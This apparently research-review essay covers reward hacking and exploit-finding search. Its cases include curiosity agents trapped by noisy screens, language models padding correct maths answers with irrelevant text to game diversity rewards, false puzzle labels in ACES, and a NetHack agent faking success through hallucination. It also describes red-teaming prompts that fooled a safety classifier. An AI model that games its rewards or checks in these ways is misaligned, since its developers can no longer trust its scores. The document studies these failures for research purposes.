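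Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it by giving an agent in a 3D maze a television whose channel it could change. Metoyer (2026) reports in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* that the television drastically slowed learning, although agents sometimes still learned to reach the maze's reward.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward a *fall* in prediction error. Random images never become more predictable, so watching them should earn no reward.

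But progress is hard to measure from a single noisy observation. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested the idea in a simulated world where some cells were predictable and others random. An agent rewarded for the fall in error after each update spent only about 15 per cent of its early training in the predictable region. After 35,000 steps, its average prediction error was 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. This is probably because updating a model on a random observation makes it fit that observation better, which looks like learning.

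*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) offers another remedy, which is trying to predict only things that the agent controls or that can affect it. This rules out the paper's example of leaves moving in the wind, which an agent could otherwise watch forever. It doesn't rule out a television with a remote control, because the agent's own actions change the picture.

In *Random network distillation*, the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed, randomly built network for the current image, rather than predicting the future. The same image always gives the same output, so the agent stops being rewarded for repeated images. But a television with unlimited images can keep showing new ones. In a maze with such a television, *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that the highest rewards still came from watching it. Adding a memory of past surprises made agents watch less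 but didn't remove the attraction. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) similarly describes a curiosity reward with which an agent would ignore a screen flipping between a few preset images but could be trapped forever by an endless series of new ones.

Noise can mislead novelty search even though it doesn't predict anything. A robot that finishes in a random place gets a different descriptor each time. If the descriptor is a position in a walled maze, the archive eventually covers the maze and random finishing points stop looking new, but that may never happen if the descriptor is an image with thousands of pixels.

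### The Pokémon agent

Dharna and colleagues describe such a case. A programmer named Whidden was training a reinforcement-learning agent to play *Pokémon Red*, in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything the game rewards. To encourage exploration, Whidden's software shrank each screen image and compared it with a stored collection. If no stored image was similar enough, the software rewarded the agent and added the new image to the collection.

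Rewarding the agent for new screen images at first helped it leave its starting room. Once outdoors, it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters produced a steady supply of new images with much less effort than walking to the next town. If ten things on a screen each have four possible appearances, they can combine in more than a million ways.

Whidden solved the problem by raising the novelty threshold, so an image had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

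This worked because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did. A threshold depends on how much has changed, not on whether the change matters. Elsewhere in the game, the player must cut down a small tree to open an important path. This changes only a small part of the screen, so a high threshold might give no reward for it. A television that filled the screen with random images would probably pass any threshold that a new town could.

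Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that perceived "flowers" instead of pixels would have avoided this trap, but that the same problem might then reappear at the level of meaning.

### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model give nearly the same answer every time, so researchers have tried adding a reward for diversity. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues usually sampled four answers to each prompt and used another model to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning. The diversity reward depended on the volume the vectors spanned. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity *c*, the squared volume is 1 − c², which is 0 if the answers mean the same and 1 if they are unrelated.

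The more obvious measure, the average distance between answers, is easier to game. Suppose four answers form two identical pairs, with a distance of 1 between the pairs. The average over all six pairings is 0.67. Four answers that are all 0.6 apart average only 0.6, although they are more varied. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and then sampled 100 answers from each:

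| Training reward | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and volume | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

Volume gave the widest range of cities, but the model gamed it on mathematical word problems, where the quality reward depended only on the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly, which earned the quality reward, and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses less alike. In one response, it calculated that a girl had 110 coins and then went on to an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five.

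The researchers then multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model switched to superficially related padding. In one response, it correctly calculated that a man spent five hours on breaks, then calculated how long he walked his dog.

The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model, a separate network that scored the whole response. The model trained for diversity was then correct on a single try 76.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for one trained on quality alone. With ten tries per problem, it got at least one right 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.9 per cent for the quality-only model. Diversity now helped because different attempts succeeded on different problems. But many reasoning tasks rely on answer checks, and the researchers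 acknowledge that their method can still be gamed on those tasks.

A reward model doesn't help if diversity has too much weight. In an instruction-following task, changing one setting to favour diversity raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### Rewarding diversity only in good answers

A *quality gate* gives a diversity reward only to answers that pass some test of quality. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested the simplest kind. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and added a bonus for differing from the others in wording or in the formulas used. They then compared four rules for which answers could earn it:

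| Answers that earn the bonus | Response length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Stayed under control | Held up |
| All answers | Exploded | Fell severely |
| Wrong answers only | Exploded | Fell severely |
| All answers, with a penalty for length | Stayed under control | Remained poor |

Longer responses could differ more. The length penalty stopped the model from using length to increase diversity, but accuracy stayed poor, so length was not the only problem.

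A bonus for unusual answers does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a correct answer earns 1, and an unusual answer earns a bonus of 0.1. If every answer can earn the bonus, the model gets an average of 0.01 per attempt for being correct and up to 0.1 for being unusual, so training mostly teaches it to be unusual. Restricting the bonus to correct answers reduces the average gain from being unusual to at most 0.001 per attempt.

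With the bonus restricted to correct answers, Hu and colleagues' best version averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a similar method without the bonus. They also offer a proof that adding the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The proof gives little protection against gaming, because by their calculation the total bonus for a finished response is its diversity multiplied by a discount, so the more unusual of two correct answers still scores higher. They also warn that the model may optimize for the bonus at the expense of the task.

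Checking only for correctness would not have stopped the padding that Chen and colleagues found, because the padded answers were correct. Hu and colleagues don't report any such padding. They capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training, which may have made padding less worthwhile. A language model that compared several methods' answers for relevance, efficiency and other qualities ranked theirs first 76.4 per cent of the time.

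*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a stricter gate for questions with no single correct answer. For each prompt, a reward model scores five responses from the original model to set a threshold. A new response can earn a diversity reward only if it reaches that threshold. The reward is the response's distance from the most similar of five other responses. The method also penalizes excessive length, changes of language and formatting faults.

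The penalties were needed even with the gate. Without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the model mixed languages, which made its responses appear more diverse. A version trained only on diversity produced the most varied responses, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers prompted it for variety.

The full method raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent, and the average distance between responses to a set of open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On one creative-writing benchmark, when the model reasoned before answering, the distance between responses tripled but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. One possible reason is that a response can pass the gate while being worse than the original model's average, because the threshold is the original model's lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between its average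 and its best.

A gate also depends on the accuracy of whatever judges quality. Dharna and colleagues describe this weakness in Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to collect varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A classifier scored how unsafe each response was. The search found strange prompts that led the classifier to label safe responses unsafe, so the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compared responses with one another, which was harder to fool.

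### False labels in an archive of puzzles

In the cases above, the solutions did vary, though not usefully. An archive can also fill with solutions that hardly vary if something corrupts their descriptors. This happened while Pourcel, Colas and colleagues were developing ACES to produce varied programming puzzles (*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, 2023).

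ACES is a version of MAP-Elites in which language models do most of the work. Each round has five steps:

1. Pick a combination of programming skills at random, such as recursion and geometry.
2. Show a generator model puzzles from the three nearest filled cells, and ask for new ones that need the chosen skills.
3. Have a solver model try each puzzle 50 times. Discard the puzzle if every attempt fails, and otherwise record its failure rate as its difficulty.
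4. Have a labeller model decide which of 20 skills the puzzle requires.
5. Store the puzzle in the cell for that combination of skills, of which there are 21,700.

In early experiments, the generator also wrote a description of each puzzle. It often paired a simple, generic puzzle with a description that listed all the requested skills, whether or not the puzzle needed them. The labeller then assigned the puzzle to a rare cell based on the description.

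The archive then helped the false labels spread. Most cells were empty at first, so a puzzle in a thinly filled region was among the nearest examples for many different targets. The generator repeatedly received that puzzle with its misleading description and produced more like it. Dharna and colleagues, who also describe this case, say the problem arose in a test that began with only three puzzles in the archive. Most of the cells eventually filled up, so the search seemed to be producing a huge variety of sophisticated puzzles.

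The exploit was in the descriptor, which the generator could influence through what it wrote. This could happen with a correct task score, since even an easy puzzle can enter an empty cell.

The remedy was to hide the generator's claims from the labeller. Dharna and colleagues report that the labeller saw only the code. In Pourcel and colleagues' system, the labeller reads the puzzle, its solution and a fresh description written by a language model that isn't told which skills the generator was aiming for. Either arrangement prevents the generator from earning a recursion label just by claiming that a puzzle needs recursion. The generator could still add a recursive function that does nothing useful, and a labeller reading the code might count it. Pourcel and colleagues say only that their change "mitigates" the problem, and they warn that any label or score from a language model can be gamed.

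They also measured the puzzles' variety in ways that the search didn't use, by comparing vector representations of the puzzles from several other models. If the number of filled cells rises while such an independent measure stays flat, the labels may be false.

Pourcel and colleagues also identified a possible exploit in the difficulty score, although they never saw it used. A puzzle could ignore the proposed solution and accept it at random one time in 50. It would have about a 64 per cent chance of being solved at least once in 50 attempts. If solved, it would usually count as extremely difficult, although solving it takes no skill.

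### A free reset

An agent can also corrupt an intrinsic reward by changing the information from which the software calculates it. Metoyer tested this with agents that had four "needs": to see a new view, to pick something up, to put something down, and to open or close something. Each need *h* runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight *w*. The agent's overall drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

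Satisfying a need lowers the drive, and the agent receives the amount by which it falls as a reward, in addition to the reward for completing the task. Metoyer chose the weights and other settings by a search over many candidates, keeping those that best helped agents learn two tasks. (The search used two methods, CMA-ES and random sampling, and this test used the reward chosen by CMA-ES.)

Metoyer then trained new agents on one of those tasks, in which they had to find a key and open a locked door. For half of them, an action that normally did nothing set every need to zero. Using it at the start of an attempt would immediately earn an intrinsic reward of about 0.64, the most available in the whole attempt. Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse.

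| | No reset | Free reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area (average success rate over training) | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Uses of the action per attempt | 0.6 | 52.4 |
| Intrinsic reward per attempt | 0.592 | 0.637 |

Agents trained only on the task's own reward had a mean area of 0.286, so with a free reset, adding the intrinsic reward was apparently worse than leaving it out. That comparison is less certain because the two groups used different random seeds.

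The reset gained the agents little, since they had been earning 0.592 of a possible 0.64 without it. The damage probably came from losing the reward's guidance. Three of the four needs never grow back during an attempt, so after one reset the agent earns nothing extra for picking up the key or opening the door.

The number of resets is weaker evidence of gaming than it appears, because failed attempts last longer and give the agent more time to use the reset. Late in training, agents chose the reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Metoyer therefore relies mainly on the difference in mean area. The test also covered only one task and one reward, and using the reset carried no penalty.

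The search for a good reward offered no protection because the reset action didn't exist during the search. Metoyer recommends including exploits in the environments used to select a reward, but designers can include only the exploits they can foresee.

### Judging what is interesting

Most people would see that the Pokémon agent's flowers weren't worth watching. OMNI (Zhang et al., 2023) tries to capture this kind of judgement by using a language model to decide which tasks are interesting. In principle, such a model could reject random images and padded answers without the designer having to list them in advance.

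A model that judges what is interesting would have to rely on the information it received. The ACES labeller, also a language model, accepted false descriptions. A search that selects for a model's approval may also find things the model wrongly considers interesting, as Rainbow Teaming found prompts that its classifier misjudged.

Good judgements can also lead an agent to a loophole elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues describe Motif, a method that turns a language model's judgements of what looks like progress into a reward. Klissarov and colleagues, who developed Motif, used it to train an agent to play the dungeon game *NetHack*. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and the agent appeared to succeed in 40 per cent of attempts.

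The agent had in fact stayed on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. This made the agent hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success accepted it. Earlier methods tested on the game had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more deeply and encounter rarer parts of the game.

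## Experiments comparing diversity-driven and objective-driven search for exploits

The *NetHack* exploit appeared when researchers tried a new exploration method, but one case can't show that the method was the cause. To test that, researchers need to compare two searches that have the same task, score and budget and differ only in how they explore. The budgets should match because a search with more tries has more chances to find an exploit.

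Researchers also have to define what counts as an exploit before they start and apply that definition to every result. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a related field, the search for situations in which a trained controller fails. Earlier comparisons had relied on failures logged while the controller was still learning. When Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 logged parking problems with the finished controller, the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent.

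A fair test should count distinct exploits, because the best score and the total number of exploits don't show how many loopholes a search found. If one search returns 100 exploits that all use the same loophole and another returns ten that use five loopholes, the designer learns more from the second. The measure of distinctness should preferably be one that neither search used. The count should also leave out exploits that were known at the start, since Xu and colleagues warn that a search that begins from known failures may just return them.

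### Scoring goals in NHL 26

The most direct comparison for exploits is *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), from the video-game company Electronic Arts. The researchers tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Human testers look for moves that beat this goalkeeper too reliably, and they have to repeat the search whenever the game changes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking player to find such moves.

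The attacker faced the goalkeeper alone. It earned a reward for each goal, plus smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game rated as promising. It had the same controls as a human player, but it could act only on every fifth frame and the software smoothed its joystick movements, so that a person could repeat whatever it found. Training stopped when the attacker scored in 90 per cent of attempts or had gone 50,000 steps without improving.

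For the objective-driven search, Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 attackers separately, each from a different random start. Nine learned to score with a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 with a backhand from the right.

The diversity-driven search, RAID, used the same learning algorithm and the same basic reward, but trained attackers one after another:

1. Train an attacker until it meets the stopping rule.
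2. Let it score 100 goals, and record its average shot position and most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the attacker scores in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts.
4. Train a new attacker that gets no reward for using the same type of shot within two metres of a listed position.

After ten rounds, RAID had found both of the strategies from the ordinary restarts and eight more.

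| Search | Attackers trained | Time | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restarts | 20 | 16 to 152 minutes each | 2 |
| RAID, first run | 30 | 48 hours in total | 19 |
| RAID, second run | 10 | 14 hours in total | 10 |

Each RAID round searches for a higher score, and the only source of diversity is the list of what earlier attackers found. The experiment therefore compares restarts with and without that list.

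The first time the researchers ran RAID, the game's developers recognized six of its strategies as exploits that human testers had already found. The exploits were still in the game because the experiment used an outdated version. The ordinary restarts produced only two strategies, so they found at most two exploits. Fuchs and colleagues don't say which six exploits RAID found, to avoid helping players cheat. They also don't say how many the testers had found, so the share that RAID missed is unknown.

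Some attackers scored without taking a shot, which surprised the researchers and exposed a fault in their software. It had at first recorded a strategy only when the attacker shot the puck, so it missed these strategies, and later attackers could keep earning rewards for them.

Averaging the shot positions caused another problem. In the eighth round of the second run, the attacker shot from one of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average position, and later attackers could still earn rewards for copying those shots.

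### How far the NHL 26 result goes

The budgets were unequal. RAID's ten-round run took 14 hours, while the 20 restarts could have taken anywhere from 5 to 51 hours in total. But the restarts trained twice as many attackers and found only a fifth as many strategies, so a larger budget probably doesn't explain RAID's lead.

More restarts might have found other strategies. If a third strategy turned up in 14 per cent of restarts, the 20 restarts would have had only a 5 per cent chance of missing it, so any strategy they missed is probably rarer than that. They could easily have missed a strategy that turns up once in 100 restarts.

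The count of distinct strategies also favours RAID because it uses the same two-metre rule that RAID enforces, so ten successful rounds were almost certain to produce ten "distinct" strategies. The six strategies that matched exploits found by human testers are stronger evidence, because the testers had found them without the rule. But people decided which strategies were exploits only after seeing them, without a fixed rule.

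The study covers one situation in one game, with two RAID runs and a descriptor that the researchers designed with advice from the developers. The two runs found many of the same strategies, but each found some that the other didn't. Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn that the absence of an exploit from a new run doesn't prove that a repair has worked. Testers still have to try the old exploit themselves.

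### Earlier work on game testing

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four automatic checks. Their game-testing system, *Wuji*, combined evolution with reinforcement learning. It selected for both winning and exploring, because an agent that only explores may never complete a difficult task and reach the bugs that come after it, while an agent that only tries to win may miss bugs along the way. Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed. It has since become a standard for comparison, and *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) measured a language-model tester against it.

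Rewards for performance can also lead to exploits. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 2020 study from Electronic Arts in which agents trained on a reward chosen by the user found exploits in shooting-game scenarios.

The company's researchers then tried rewarding exploration alone in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021). They built a map 500 metres square with climbable walls, lifts and sequences of jumps, and planted faults in it. An agent earned the largest reward for reaching a point more than five metres from anywhere the agents had already been. The reward for returning to a point shrank to zero over 500 visits.

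With 320 agents training at once, the search covered 90 per cent of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random reached only the easily accessible areas, even though they too could start from places visited earlier. The curious agents found planted faults, such as a section of wall that they could walk through, and others that nobody had planted. In one place, agents got stuck between two objects until the physics software threw them into the sky and out of the map. In another, they climbed a wall at a badly sloped corner to reach a platform that should have required a lift.

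Gordillo and colleagues clearly defined one kind of exploit as leaving the area that the designer had marked out. Their software stored a route only if it crossed the boundary well away from earlier crossings, which helped to separate new exploits from repeats. But they had no agents trained to maximize a score, so the experiment can't show whether objective-driven search would have missed the same faults.

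Newer studies have mostly compared coverage. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, found that several curious agents working together covered more of a game in less time than a single agent. *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent* (2025) describes a method that executed over 94 per cent of the branches in changed game code, nearly twice as many as ordinary reinforcement learning, while completing 98 per cent of its tasks. Wider coverage gives a search more chances to find an exploit, but a search can run faulty code without triggering the fault.

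### Finding failures in trained controllers

Comparisons that count failures are more common in the testing of trained controllers, where the controller stays fixed and the search looks for starting situations in which it fails, such as a road that a simulated car drives off. These failures aren't exploits, because the controller doesn't gain a high score from them. But like exploits, they are weaknesses the designer didn't know about, and a search can waste computation by finding the same one repeatedly.

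*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared random testing with MAP-Elites, novelty search and MDPFuzz, a specialized method that steers towards unfamiliar sequences of events. The study gave every method 5,000 tests, repeated each experiment ten times and defined failure in advance, for example as a walking robot's body hitting the ground. The table shows how many faults each method found relative to random testing.

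| Controller's task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land a spacecraft | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
| Walk over obstacles | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Drive a taxi on a grid | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Novelty search's results also depended on the descriptor. On the walking task, with one descriptor it found 90 per cent more faults than random testing, and with another it found about 20 per cent fewer. MAP-Elites, which kept the situations where the controller earned the least reward, beat random testing with each of the four descriptors tried.

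The number of distinct faults depended on how the researchers classified them. In the spacecraft task, MAP-Elites found 189 per cent more kinds of faulty landing than random testing when they classified landings by position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground. But the failures MAP-Elites found were less varied than those from random testing when they compared where the spacecraft ended up. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft may have touched down in many places and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

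None of these methods selected for failure alone, so the experiment compares diversity with chance rather than with objective-driven search. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) made that second comparison in *The Pursuit of Diversity*. An earlier tool, INDAGO, evolves situations in which a neural network predicts that the controller will fail. They added a second objective that favours situations different from those already chosen. Their version found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures than INDAGO in a simulated car and up to 40 per cent more in a parking controller, and it reduced the time needed to find a failure by up to 67 per cent.

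A strength of this experiment is that the diverse search couldn't score well just by varying irrelevant details of the starting situation. The search compared starting situations, but the researchers counted distinct failures by grouping the controllers' movements. But Bartlett and colleagues tried eight versions of their method, and "up to" refers to the most favourable results. Both tools also began from failures recorded during training, the practice that Xu and colleagues criticize, so the counts may include failures that were already known.

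Applications built on language models show a similar difference. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compared a search for failures with versions that also sought variety, giving each two hours. One of the diverse versions covered a wider range than the original search on all five applications. It found many more failures than random sampling did, and they were about as varied. Selecting for failure seems to have reduced the variety that random sampling had without any special method.

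*TESTNAV* (2026) searches for altered inputs that damage a model's performance while staying close to the originals. A version that selected only for damage often caused it by spoiling the input, which reveals little about the model's weaknesses. It found far fewer of the best trade-offs between damage and closeness than the full method. A version that selected only for closeness came much nearer to the full method, so how much a single objective limits the search depends heavily on which objective is used.

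*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used MAP-Elites to find match situations that a football-playing system called TiZero handled badly. A comparison version kept the same kind of archive but filled it with new random situations instead of altering stored ones. The two did about equally well at first, but the comparison version, which couldn't build on its finds, later fell behind. In the situations MAP-Elites found, TiZero passed to offside players, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle opponents who walked with the ball. The experiment had three repeats and did not include a search that selected only for the worst failure.

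All these studies depend on having a correct rule for identifying failures. In the Rainbow Teaming case that Dharna and colleagues describe, anyone counting successes would have mistaken the entries that fooled the classifier for varied and effective attacks.

### Images that fool a neural network

The choice between diversity-driven and objective-driven search sometimes seems to make no difference. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures that an image-recognition network would confidently place in one of 1,000 categories, such as starfish or baseball. They hoped for recognizable pictures, but evolution produced static and abstract patterns, many of which the network labelled with over 99 per cent confidence.

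Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites with one cell per category, and each new image replaced the current image in every cell where it scored higher. They report that evolving images for a single category gave the same result, but they don't show the data. This comparison isn't a strong test of diversity, because the cells represented different targets rather than different ways of reaching one target. For example, the archive kept only the highest-scoring starfish image, even if another image fooled the network in a different way.

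How a genome described an image mattered much more. When each pixel had its own numbers, evolution produced images that looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence was only 21.6 per cent, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99 per cent. Other genomes encoded a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. These genomes produced regular patterns, with a median confidence of 88.1 per cent after 5,000 generations.

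Nguyen and colleagues then used gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts each pixel in the direction that raises the network's confidence. This objective-driven search, which has no population, produced a third kind of fooling image. All three methods exploited the network's confidence in images unlike any it had learned from, but the images they produced looked quite different.

Separate runs of evolution also found different patterns for the same categories, whereas restarts in *NHL 26* kept returning to two strategies. Perhaps the network had so many comparable weaknesses that chance determined which one a run found, while two strategies in the hockey game were clearly easier or more rewarding than the rest.

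The researchers tried to close the loophole by retraining networks to recognize fooling images. They did this for 15 rounds with a network that reads handwritten digits, and evolution still found new images that earned 99.99 per cent confidence. Retraining worked better on the network with 1,000 categories, where median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent after one round. Finding many distinct exploits doesn't guarantee that a designer can list or repair them all.

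### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues describe the *NetHack* agent that used hallucination to complete the Oracle task in *Motif* (2023). The language model judged only the game's on-screen messages, and the exploration reward for a message fell each time it recurred within an attempt. Trained on this reward and the task's own reward, the agent had a success rate of about 30 per cent (Dharna and colleagues give 40 per cent).

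To use the exploit, the agent has to survive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, and then eat it. While hallucinating, it must also avoid attacking the next monster, even if that monster attacks. An agent trained only on the task's reward didn't find the exploit, because the task gives no reward for any of the earlier steps.

Klissarov and colleagues' explanation that their reward led to deeper exploration is a conjecture, and another of their experiments suggests that the direction of exploration also matters. They reworded the language model's instructions without changing the meaning much, then trained a new agent on the resulting reward. This agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle instead of using the exploit, although the two versions performed about equally well on the game's overall score.

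### When selecting for the score works better

Diversity is less useful to a designer who only wants to know whether a score has any serious loophole, because one exploit is enough to answer that. Objective-driven search may reach the highest-scoring exploit sooner. In *NHL 26*, each restart settled on one of the two dominant strategies within about two and a half hours. RAID should find its first strategy just as quickly, because its first round is the same as an ordinary restart. The extra computation comes in the later rounds. In the longer run, all of the first ten rounds produced a strategy that passed the 10 per cent threshold, but only nine of the next 20 did.

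Searches that reward novelty throughout can have this drawback from the start. Most of the places that Gordillo and colleagues' agents mapped were presumably harmless, and novelty search did worse than chance at finding faults in the taxi controller. Fuchs and colleagues avoided a general exploration bonus because they expected it to make the attackers worse at scoring.

In a made-up example, a search can produce 100 distinguishable behaviours. Two are exploits with the highest scores, and each takes 1,000 tries to perfect. A search that divides 10,000 tries evenly makes 100 tries at each behaviour and perfects neither exploit. An objective-driven search can perfect one exploit in 1,000 tries, but may use the other 9,000 on tiny variations of it. Ten rounds of 1,000 tries, each excluding what earlier rounds found, could perfect both if every round seeks the highest remaining score.

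Bartlett and colleagues found failures sooner with the diverse version of their search, which shows that diversity doesn't always slow a search down. But the first failure a search finds isn't necessarily the most serious, so their results don't show which kind of search reaches the top-scoring exploit first.

More varied results also take more work to check. The ordinary hockey restarts left two strategies to review, while the longer RAID run left 19. RAID can't distinguish an exploit from a good way to score, so someone who knows the game has to watch each strategy and decide.

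## Where each kind of search meets the proxy's errors

Diverse search found more exploits or failures than its rivals in some of these experiments but not in others. A simple model of the score helps to explain why. Suppose every solution's score is the sum of two numbers:

U = V + X

Here U is the score, V is the goal value (how well the solution does what the designer wants) and X is the proxy error, which is negative if the score understates the goal value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this model to study language models trained on imperfect rewards.

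A solution can get a high score from a high goal value, a large error or some of each. High scorers therefore tend to have more of both than the average solution, and a designer who picks the highest score also selects for error without meaning to. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a solution that scores *u* points above average has an error that is above average by

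u × σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_V²)

points on average, where σ_X and σ_V are the standard deviations of the error and the goal value. If the two vary equally, half of a high scorer's lead is error. If the error varies half as much as the goal value, a fifth of the lead is error, and if it varies twice as much, four fifths is.

### An example with 10,000 samples

Suppose V and X are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. A search draws 10,000 random samples and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected sample scores about 5.4, of which about 2.7 is error.

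A quality-diversity search could instead sort the same samples by behaviour into 100 cells of 100 and keep the best in each, roughly as MAP-Elites does. The best of 100 samples lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so each elite scores about 3.5 with an error of 1.8. The table gives the results for other numbers of cells.

| Cells | Samples per cell | Average score of an elite | Average error of an elite |
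|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row represents objective-driven search, which selects for extreme scores. Quality-diversity search selects for less extreme scores within each cell. In the bottom row, every sample survives regardless of its score, as in pure novelty search, so selection doesn't favor error and the average error is zero. Individual samples still have errors, and the largest of the 10,000 is about 3.9.

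The elites in an archive have less error on average than the single solution that objective-driven search returns, but some of them have more. The archive of 100 includes that single solution, because the best of all 10,000 samples is also the best in its own cell. A designer who takes only the top-scoring elite therefore gets the same solution, with the same error of 2.7. About ten of the 100 elites have larger errors, and the largest is about 3.7 on average. Those elites didn't have the highest score overall because their goal values were lower. Their larger errors make the archive useful to a designer looking for loopholes but risky for one who plans to use every elite.

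More search does no harm in this example. Going from 10,000 samples to a million raises the winner's error from 2.7 to 3.4, but its goal value rises by the same amount. The winner is never a full exploit, with a high score and almost no goal value. That would require errors that follow a different pattern.

### When a few errors are enormous

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows, so extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. The normal distribution has a light tail.

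Kwa and colleagues consider a search that accepts only solutions above a threshold score, and study how the average goal value of those solutions changes as the threshold rises. They assume error and goal value are independent. If the error's tail is light enough, as with the normal distribution, the average goal value rises without limit, provided goal values have no upper bound. If the error's tail is heavy and the goal value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to that of a random solution, because a very high score is then far more likely to come from one huge error than from a fairly large error and a fairly high goal value together. They call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

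The next table compares the earlier example with a heavy-tailed one, in which the error is always at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*². The heavy-tailed column shows median errors.

| | Goal value, normal error | Error, normal error | Goal value, heavy-tailed error | Error, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Best of 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 120 |

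When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, searching more makes the chosen solution worse. Dividing the samples into cells reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, because an elite with a goal value of 0.3 comes from a cell that probably also contained a solution with a goal value of about 2.5.

Cells protect better against exploits that are huge but rare. Suppose errors are normal again, except that one sample in 1,000 uses a loophole that adds 100 points. Ten thousand samples then contain about ten such exploits, and objective-driven search will almost certainly return one. If the exploits fall evenly across 100 cells, about 90 cells contain none and keep the same kind of elite as before.

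This protection weakens as the search gets longer. With a million samples, each cell receives 10,000, and nearly every cell ends up with an exploit. The protection lasts longer if the loophole works for only one kind of behaviour, because all the exploits land in one cell and the other 99 have none.

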